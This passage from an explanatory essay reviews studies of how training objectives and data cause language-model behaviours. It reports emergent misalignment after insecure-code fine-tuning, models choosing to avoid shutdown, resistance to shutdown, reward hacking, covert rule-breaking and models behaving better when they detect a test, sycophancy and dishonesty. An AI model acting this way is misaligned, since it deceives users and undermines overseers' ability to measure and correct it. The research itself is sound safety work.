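A reward coefficient is more like the pill. Developers set it directly, and the list of other details to specify is fairly short: the other coefficients, the drift penalty, the prompts and the number of updates. How much detail is necessary also depends on the outcome, as VanderWeele notes. The model would flatter 23% of the time under one version of removing approval and 15% under the other, but it would usually be blunt under both.

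Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Skipping reinforcement learning to test the approval signal is an extreme case. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, accepts that practical interventions have side effects but denies that this makes the effect of obesity undefined. He defines a variable's effect as what would follow from a minimal, ideal intervention that sets the variable and leaves everything else intact. Researchers can ask how smoking affects cancer even if they can vary only cigarette advertising. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had objected that, for policy, we generally want to know what would happen under the actual policy, including its side effects.

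Both questions make sense for a language model. A developer deciding whether to drop the approval signal needs Cartwright's question, and should compare the current model with the one that would actually replace it, including any retuning of the other coefficients. Someone investigating what the signal did to an existing model is asking something closer to Pearl's question. But there is more than one candidate for the minimal intervention, because removing approval changes either the other coefficients or the total of all the coefficients. Pearl discusses a similar case in physics, where the pressure of a gas never changes without a change in its volume, temperature or amount. He argues that pressure still has effects of its own, however we change it. His argument works when the different ways of making the change lead to the same result, which the approval example shows is not guaranteed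 for reward coefficients.

Counterfactual claims about training are still meaningful. If a developer fully specifies the runs with and without the objective, comparing them gives a definite answer, however the developer chose to remove the objective. The developer should include that choice in the claim, as in "removing the approval signal, with the other coefficients unchanged, cuts flattery by 34 points".

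Trying several versions is better still. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues that if several treatments in weight-loss trials cause weight loss by different mechanisms and improve health by similar amounts, it may be reasonable to credit the weight loss itself. Similarly, a developer could remove the approval signal with rescaling, remove it without rescaling, and replace it with random scores. If flattery fell by about the same amount each time, the conclusion would not depend on the choice of comparison.

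### Six fine-tuning objectives on the same tasks

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) mainly varied the training objective. They fine-tuned instruction-following models on harmless material, including school mathematics problems, and then measured how often five standard jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded. They used the same learning rate and batch size for all runs and compared them after equal numbers of training tokens.

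One group of models was trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Others were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning, or odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning. Another objective added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Conditional fine-tuning put a control token in front of each prompt. Inoculation prompting added an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the prompts, in the hope that the model would then misbehave only on request.

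After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the success rate of jailbreaks was similar for all six objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, it had risen most steeply for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and was lowest for ORPO. The effect of the objective therefore depended on the length of training, and a short experiment would have found almost no difference between the six.

The averages over all training lengths are less clear. On the mathematics data, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time for ORPO, 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% for the drift penalty, with margins of 1.0 to 1.6 points. The drift penalty's rate is the highest of the six, although the paper concludes that it substantially reduces vulnerability. On legal questions, the six averages range from 11.8% to 12.3% with margins of almost two points, so they are indistinguishable.

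The training data also changed with the objective. For DPO and ORPO, Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe answers as the rejected response in each pair, so these models received information about safety that supervised fine-tuning did not provide. That could explain ORPO's low jailbreak rate, though DPO had the same kind of information and did much worse. ORPO may also have changed the model less. After 800,000 tokens on the mathematics data, it reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, with similar jailbreak rates of 8.7% and 9.3%. Repeating the ORPO runs with rejected answers that were wrong but harmless would help separate the effect of the objective's form from that of the examples' content.

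### Changing what a base model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave worse because so much of what people write about AI describes it behaving badly. The study kept next-word prediction as the objective throughout and changed the training text. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

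The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed the 9.3% of the main pretraining data that matched a blocklist of terms about AI. As a neutral replacement, they repeated documents from the remaining data, so both models trained for the same length of time. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

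The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would serve an AI's own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the scenarios, and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect spread beyond them. Before post-training, the models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
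|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and the effect of the bad ones did not extend to the held-out scenarios. The filtered model supports the hypothesis less directly than it seems to, because the blocklist covered general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. The lower rate is therefore the effect of removing nearly all talk of AI, both good and bad.

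Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A difference in pretraining had survived about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. But the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Those documents had opposite effects in the base model and the finished one, so a measurement on the base model would have given the wrong direction for their effect on the chatbot.

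The experiment is more about data than the objective, which was next-word prediction in all four cases. It would not support the claim that next-word prediction made a model misbehave, since the same objective produced rates of 9% and 51%.

### Swapping instruction data between base models

Users see a chatbot only after fine-tuning, so they can easily attribute to fine-tuning behaviour that the base model already had. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether 32 cognitive biases came from the base model. One was the framing effect, in which a treatment seems better when described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". They scored each bias by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one that invites the bias. Scores range from −1, the strongest bias opposite to the expected direction, to 1, the strongest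 bias in the expected direction.

In one study, researchers chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose released fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. On one test of whether beliefs distort judgments of logical validity, for example, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the data caused them, but if the base model did, the biases should stay the same when the data changed.

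On the biases where the released models differed in direction, most OLMo-based models remained negative and most T5-based models remained positive. To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point and used the silhouette score to measure how well different groupings fitted the points. The score is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Publicly available versions of two other base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

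This is good evidence that the base model mattered more than the instruction data, at least for these biases and datasets. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so even models with the same base differed a lot. The swap also can't show which feature of the base model mattered. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, and T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. Attributing the biases to "pretraining" doesn't distinguish between these differences.

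### Why one run per condition is not enough

Itzhak and colleagues found that, for some biases, one seed gave a score near zero while another, with the same objective and data, gave a much higher one. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge-test scores. Comparing a single pair of runs could therefore suggest an effect where there is none, or hide a real one.

Suppose that the rate of a behaviour varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $n$ runs per condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

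$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points, two single runs with no real difference between them will differ by up to about 8 points 95% of the time. With three runs per condition, that range shrinks to about 5 points. Testing each model on more prompts doesn't shrink it further, because that only measures the same models more precisely.

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so their error bars show variation between eight ways of wording the prompts, not between seeds. Their drop from 45% to 9% is much too large to be explained by any plausible difference between seeds. The rise from 45% to 51% could be, especially as it did not appear on the held-back scenarios. They cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but explain that checking this themselves would have taken too much compute. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an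 H100, a chip used for training AI, so three seeds for all four conditions would have taken 240,000 hours. Vennemeyer and colleagues report no repeats over seeds either, which matters more because many of their differences are only a point or two.

Because results vary between seeds, $Y(0)$ is a distribution, which VanderWeele's criterion allows. The claim "the model would not have mentioned goblins without this reward" should therefore be replaced by one such as "in nine out of ten runs without this reward, the rate would have been below 0.1%". Using the same seed for the runs with and without the reward makes them more alike at the start, but in reinforcement learning the two models soon generate different rollouts and learn from different text.

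### From a small run to a deployed model

Few people can afford to retrain a leading model to find out where a behaviour came from, so most evidence comes from smaller models or cheaper training. These experiments can show that an objective can produce a behaviour, and in which direction it pushes under the conditions tested. They can also rule out a claim that the objective always has a given effect, but they can't show how large the effect was in a particular deployed model.

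Itzhak and colleagues provide a rare check on how closely a copy trained with less compute resembles the original. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. The average bias scores of their copies correlated with those of the released models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Correlations of that size account for only about 24% and 35% of the variation between biases, even though the copies started from the same base models as the originals. The researchers nonetheless interpret the results as showing that the original pattern largely survives.

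Results from small models may also not apply to deployed ones. Tice and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in production, and they did not use reinforcement learning, which now shapes most leading chatbots. Their models also could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the test measured which action a model chose in a hypothetical scenario. They mention earlier evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size, which would make their result an underestimate, but much longer post-training could reduce that influence. Failing to find a behaviour in a small model is even weaker evidence, because the model may not be capable of it.

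Developers can get closer by branching from a checkpoint of the deployed model and repeating only the later part of training. Tice and colleagues did this on a small scale by training the finished base model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The extra training was less than 0.2% of the original run, so developers could repeat it with several seeds.

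To test whether the goblins would appear without the Nerdy reward, OpenAI could return to the checkpoint from just before GPT-5.4's reinforcement learning and repeat that stage several times with the reward and several times without it. It would also have to repeat any later fine-tuning with examples built from each run's own rollouts, because the original examples would reintroduce the goblins. Outside researchers have neither the checkpoint nor the reward, and the cost of retraining gives even developers a reason to look for estimates that avoid it.

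## When changing one objective changes other behaviours

If OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 without the Nerdy reward, the new model would probably differ in more than how often it mentioned goblins. It might also joke less or write shorter answers. Behaviours are coupled when training a model towards one also changes another. In that case, a counterfactual run like this one shows the objective's effect on all the coupled behaviours together, including some that never affected the score.

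### Overlapping tests and general damage

Two behaviours can seem linked because the tests for them partly measure the same thing. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to use sympathetic phrases, then tests it for flattery with a judge that counts sympathetic phrases as flattery. The flattery score will rise even if the chatbot praises users no more than before. To rule this out, the developer needs a second test where sympathetic phrases alone don't raise the score, such as factual questions with checkable answers.

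Further training can also do general damage. A model that learns a new task may lose some of its earlier training whatever the task is, so its refusals or its arithmetic may get worse for reasons unrelated to the behaviour in the new data. The control for this is a stricter kind of neutral stage, in which a copy of the same model trains on matched data, which has the same amount, format and topics but lacks the behaviour. If $B_{\text{behaviour}}$ and $B_{\text{matched}}$ are the rates of the second behaviour in the two copies, the part due to coupling is

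$$C=B_{\text{behaviour}}-B_{\text{matched}}.$$

Testing unrelated skills helps too, because a model that has become worse at everything has probably suffered general damage.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world, although its training examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want. A copy they fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so general damage from fine-tuning cannot explain the result.

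The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

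Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, scored significantly worse than their secure-code copies on both seeds, and three more did so on one seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion weights. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the effect correlated with model size at 0.67, though the largest models account for most of that correlation. An experiment on a small model could therefore miss a coupling that exists in a larger deployed model.

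In the affected models, misalignment also appeared late. After 8 of its 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill with both seeds, and it was not yet significantly less aligned than the secure-code copy. In all, seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. At the last checkpoint before that happened, they had learned 93% of the skill on average, and five had learned at least 90%. Stopping training there would have kept most of the trained behaviour and avoided the misalignment.

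A non-significant difference doesn't show that there was no difference, since 720 completions can miss a small rise. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so stopping early may have hidden the problem in that model without preventing it. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse only about as much as its secure-code copy, which is more convincing evidence that stopping early prevented the problem. At least in DeepSeek-V3.1, the same objective and data produced insecure code with or without broader misalignment, depending on how long training lasted.

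Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 did worse on the sentence completions, compared with 28% of model-seed combinations for insecure code. But the completions cover harm and human safety, as does reckless medical advice, so part of the drop reflects the trained behaviour itself. Only seven of the 12 models got worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These declines are better evidence of coupling, although reckless advice is often false, so TruthfulQA may also overlap slightly with the training.

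### Warmth, errors and sycophancy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training chatbots to be warmer changes their other behaviours. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validating language but the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites and asked them questions with checkable answers.

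On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical exam questions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap widened to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief, for example that the capital of France is London, the gap was 11 points.

The objection about overlapping tests applies to some of the evidence on sycophancy, because the training responses contained validating language and agreeing with a user's mistake is a form of validation. The plain questions avoid this problem because they give the model no opinion to validate. In the analysis of false beliefs, the gap on plain questions was already 6.8 points, so only about 4 of the 11 points are specific to sycophancy. The rest is a more general loss of accuracy, which is the clearer case of coupling.

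To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the test conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not itself cause the errors. However, a direct style might improve accuracy, and comparing warm with cold would then exaggerate the harm from warmth. That may have happened with Llama-70b, which improved slightly after cold training, while Qwen-32b and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy. A rewrite that kept the original style would be a better control. The GPT-4o comparison is also less exact, because the cold version needed a lower learning rate.

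The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer relying on these tests would have concluded that the training changed only style. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but this explains little of the 7.4-point gap, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

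A system prompt asking the original models to be warm produced a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy. This suggests that the models already associated warmth with inaccuracy to some extent, and that the warmth training strengthened this link.

### Reward hacking and the wording of the training prompt

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers as evidence that reinforcement learning with reward hacking can also produce emergent misalignment. The misaligned behaviour then appears in situations that the reward never scored, as the goblins did outside the Nerdy personality.

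Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe a finding from production training that filtering out episodes with reward hacking did not remove the later misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Taylor and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on reward hacks even without harmful content, though the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion weights.

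The wording of the training prompts affects how much training on one behaviour changes others. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model trained on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly ask for such code. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested this technique, called inoculation prompting. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring back much of the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues would expect inoculation prompting to work for reward hacking too, since a model that uses an exploit the prompt permits is following instructions rather than cheating.

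### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a program to find more. It generates sets of about 150 prompts and responses, fine-tunes a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set, and checks whether one of eight target behaviours has become more common. The targets include resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. It selects for datasets that look ordinary and whose effects other language models fail to predict.

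Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still increased the target behaviour when a stronger model judged the responses. One dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets produced their side effect in all five. The share was 53% among the datasets whose effects had been hardest to predict.

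People are poor at predicting these effects. Ye and colleagues showed datasets from the collection to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets changed several behaviours at once.

The collection does not show how often ordinary training data has side effects, because the program searched for data that did. Ye and colleagues also had no matched control, since they compared each fine-tuned model with the original and not with a copy trained on other data. The missing control matters because 67% of the datasets in the human study made the model more likely to resist shutdown. The researchers believe fine-tuning made the model engage with questions it had previously met with disclaimers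 or stock refusals. If so, almost any fine-tuning might have increased resistance to shutdown, and we learn little about the particular dataset from the increase. Some side effects also did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again.

Such side effects do reach deployed models. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset for teaching business skills, but only after releasing the model. Anthropic then used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

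### Personas, forgetting and shared weights

Marks and colleagues attribute many of these linked changes in behaviour to the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. Marks and colleagues expect a training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's response to its prompt. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general.

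On this account, behaviours should change together when they are associated in human writing. For example, training on outdated names for birds led a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly expected warm models to make more errors because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. The effect of inoculation prompting also fits, since writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice. Marks and colleagues add evidence from inside networks and from experiments in which models adopted a behaviour after training on documents that merely described it.

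Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. If this were the only cause, the misaligned model should resemble the model before that training, and harmless data should do about as much damage as harmful data. The secure-code controls contradict the second prediction. Schreiber and Goldstein did find that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). But those models also had more alignment to lose, and the researchers warn that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

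Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question. On the two larger sets of questions, average harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation, and most of the misaligned models' scores differed significantly from the pretrained ones. They also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the answers with the most votes or those with the fewest. Both caused some broad misalignment, but the unpopular answers caused more. Forgetting may therefore contribute, but the content of the data has a separate effect.

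A simpler explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If this is right, an update should carry over most to prompts that the network represents similarly to the training prompts, whatever the response means, so misalignment should be strongest on those prompts.

Li and colleagues tested this by recording the network's internal values for 822 prompts before fine-tuning and measuring each prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the closest prompts tended to produce the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and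 reported the layer with the best correlation. For three of the four datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to answer harmfully. But the correlation also held for insecure code, where open-endedness does not explain it.

Changing the format of the training data, for example by turning bad medical advice into code with the same content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A persona account based only on the writer's character would not predict such a large drop. By contrast, when a model was told in its system prompt to act evil, its harmfulness was not related to distance. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona.

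Askin and colleagues removed human characters altogether by training a small network from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two valid answers, neither of them harmful. They trained the network to give one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind on a single task and topic. The change spread to other tasks and topics, especially to similar tasks. So shared weights can make a behaviour spread without any persona. In a parallel experiment with real language models, misalignment also spread more readily to the same task on a new topic (from health advice to money advice, for example) than to a new task on the same topic.

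Yet in the same experiment with language models, fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples from almost any task and topic removed nearly all its misalignment, even on tasks quite unlike those examples. Similarity alone explains this result less well. It looks more like the fine-tuning restored a general disposition, whether that means a persona or the earlier safety training.

Inoculation prompting does not settle the matter either. An explicit request for insecure code makes the training prompts less like ordinary questions, so the shared-weights account also predicts that less misalignment will spread to those questions. Researchers could also train with an equally unusual instruction that gives no reason to write insecure code. If misalignment still spread with that instruction but not with the explicit request, that would support the persona account, because both prompts would differ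 about equally from ordinary questions.

The explanations are partly compatible, since a network trained on human writing may represent two prompts as similar partly because they evoke the same persona. At present, similarity is the best predictor of where misalignment will appear, but personas explain more naturally why seemingly unrelated behaviours, such as using old bird names and miscounting the states, occur together.

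### Awareness of being tested

Coupling can also distort measurements of the behaviour the developer meant to change. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. If the training makes a model more likely to detect tests, its score will improve by more than its behaviour in real use.

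Suppose that before training a model treats 10% of test scenarios as tests, and acts covertly in 4% of those and 20% of the others. Its overall rate is

$$0.1\times4\%+0.9\times20\%=18.4\%.$$

After training, the model treats 60% of scenarios as tests. It acts covertly in 2% of those and 10% of the others, so its overall rate of covert action is 5.2%, which is 13.2 percentage points lower than before training. If it had still treated only 10% of scenarios as tests, the rate would have been 9.2%, so 4 of those points came from the model treating more scenarios as tests. In real use, where nothing suggested a test, the rate would have fallen from 20% to 10%. This calculation assumes that the scenarios a model treats as tests are otherwise like the rest, which may not be true.

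OpenAI and Apollo also edited the models' written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the rate of covert actions. Awareness of being tested was therefore a cause of the measured behaviour, and it may have accounted for part of the improvement. The same paper cites a later study of open-weight models in which such edits had little effect on the answers, so the size of this problem probably varies between models.

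Awareness of being tested is hard to control for because it is hard to measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted awareness, in which a model mentions a test without being asked, from prompted awareness, in which it can tell tests from real use when asked. The institute found that the two can move in opposite directions. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while the rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Discarding the responses that mention a test would therefore leave much of the awareness in place.

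Ordinary training can increase awareness too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave an honesty test to successive versions of Olmo 3 (published by Ettinger and colleagues). In the 32-billion-weight version, the share of responses showing at least weak signs of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous, but the rise suggests that training designed for other purposes can change how a model responds to being tested.

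Researchers can separate the effect of a model's awareness of being tested from the intended effect by making the tests more realistic, or by adding and removing remarks about testing in the reasoning of both the trained model and the comparison model. If the two models still differ when their awareness is the same, awareness does not explain the difference.

### What the comparison still shows

A training objective can cause behaviour it was not meant to teach. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models made more mistakes than the originals, and the cold models show that fine-tuning on the same conversations need not have that effect. The warmth training therefore caused the extra mistakes, even though no example was meant to teach them. A developer who looked only for training that rewarded mistakes could miss this cause.

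The comparison model, which lacks the warmth training, makes fewer mistakes than the deployed model, but it also shows less empathy and writes longer answers. If users trust it more, we cannot tell from the comparison which of these differences is responsible. We also cannot conclude that a developer must choose between warmth and accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested only some ways of producing warmth. They suggest training on examples that are both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist disagreeing with a client.

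Claims about coupled behaviours should therefore specify how the model learned the trained behaviour. "Training on insecure code made DeepSeek-V3.1 misaligned" is true after 40 steps with ordinary prompts, but the evidence does not support it after 8 steps. The choice of training examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5% of a harmful dataset produced misalignment in up to 60% of answers, while another selection of the same size produced it in only 20%. It also cites a comparison of several methods for keeping the trained behaviour while preventing its spread, none of which fully succeeded. So for some behaviours, nobody yet knows how to train a comparison model that differs only in that behaviour.

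## Dividing the credit when objectives interact

Sometimes two stages of training together produce a behaviour that neither produces alone. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such cases on purpose in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters with two behaviours each. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Quanquer is an alien fascinated by quantum mechanics who wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl's favourite animal is the owl and its favourite tree is the acacia.

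For each character, the researchers used a language model to write 1,000 documents describing both behaviours, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. They trained a model to predict this text, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours, such as explaining science like a rubber duck. To test for the other behaviour, they sampled 100 answers to ten questions.

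The untrained behaviour never appeared in models that had only been trained on the documents or only been fine-tuned. In models with both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and on which of two open-weight models the researchers used. For example, a model trained on the documents and fine-tuned only to talk like a rubber duck began telling users to let their friendships drift away. This is an interaction, because the effect of the fine-tuning depends on whether the model was also trained on the documents. Both stages used next-word prediction, so the interaction is strictly between two sets of data, but dividing the credit between two reward signals poses the same problem.

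To check whether any fine-tuning would have brought out the untrained behaviour that the documents described, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on similar behaviours that the documents did not mention, such as preferring cats or eagles, or explaining science like Mickey Mouse. The untrained behaviour then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching fine-tuning. For Acaciawl, the documents may explain some of this difference, because the instructions for writing them specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The instructions for Ducky had no such rule, yet its rates were only 4% and 0%.

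When the researchers replaced the fine-tuning with a system prompt that asked for the first behaviour, the second still appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that had not been given the documents. The coupling worked in both directions for two of the characters, but for the third, fine-tuning on hostility to friendship never produced the rubber-duck style.

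Hahm and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the two linked behaviours never appeared in the same document. They added 1,000 documents about a new character that shares Ducky's hostility to friendship and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates, and used a language model to check that no document described both whisky and the rubber-duck style. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. The corresponding rates were 71% for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl. Someone looking for the source of the whisky recommendation would find nothing about whisky in the fine-tuning data and no document connecting it with the rubber-duck style. The effect plausibly passed through the shared behaviour, but this is untested because the researchers report no run with the whisky documents and without the original Ducky documents.

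The study's error bars come from resampling answers, not from repeating the training, though the main result appeared in all six combinations of model and character. Its zeros may also be small positive rates, because a behaviour with a true rate of about 3% could fail to appear in 100 independent answers. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1%, and the documents and the fine-tuning each multiply the odds by 30. Either one alone raises the rate to 2.9%, which a small test could miss, while both together raise it to 47%. Each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount whether or not the other is present, so an interaction in percentage points need not mean that the two stages act on each other inside the network.

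### Removing, adding and sharing

Consider two objectives, A and B, and a behaviour whose rate we know for all four possible models. The following rates, in percent, are invented:

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Joint necessity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In all three cases the deployed model, trained on both objectives, shows the behaviour 90% of the time. In the additive case, objective A contributes 60 percentage points and objective B contributes 30, whether or not the other is present. In joint necessity, the behaviour needs both objectives, as Ducky's hostility to friendship needed both the documents and the fine-tuning. In overdetermination, either objective alone is enough.

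One simple measure of A's effect is how much the rate falls when A is removed from the deployed model's training, $v(AB)-v(B)$, where $v$ is the rate under the listed objectives. Another is how much the rate rises when A is added to training that has neither objective, $v(A)-v(\varnothing)$. In the additive case, both measures give 60 points. Under joint necessity, removing A lowers the rate by 90 points, but adding A alone has no effect. Under overdetermination, removing A has no effect, but adding it alone raises the rate by 90 points.

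Neither measure divides the credit reliably. Under joint necessity the removal effects of A and B add up to 180 points, twice the rise that needs explaining, and the addition effects add up to zero. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 whose shares always add up to the total. It was meant for dividing the winnings of a group whose members earn more together than apart. To apply it here, we imagine introducing the objectives one at a time and credit each with the change in the rate when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. With two objectives there are only two orders, so

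$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big].$$

This is the average of the addition effect and the removal effect. The orders are only a device for sharing credit and do not have to match the order of training. The size of the interaction is

$$I=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing),$$

which is zero when the effects are additive. The three cases give these results in percentage points, with A before B:

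| Case | Effect of removing | Effect of adding | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 0 |
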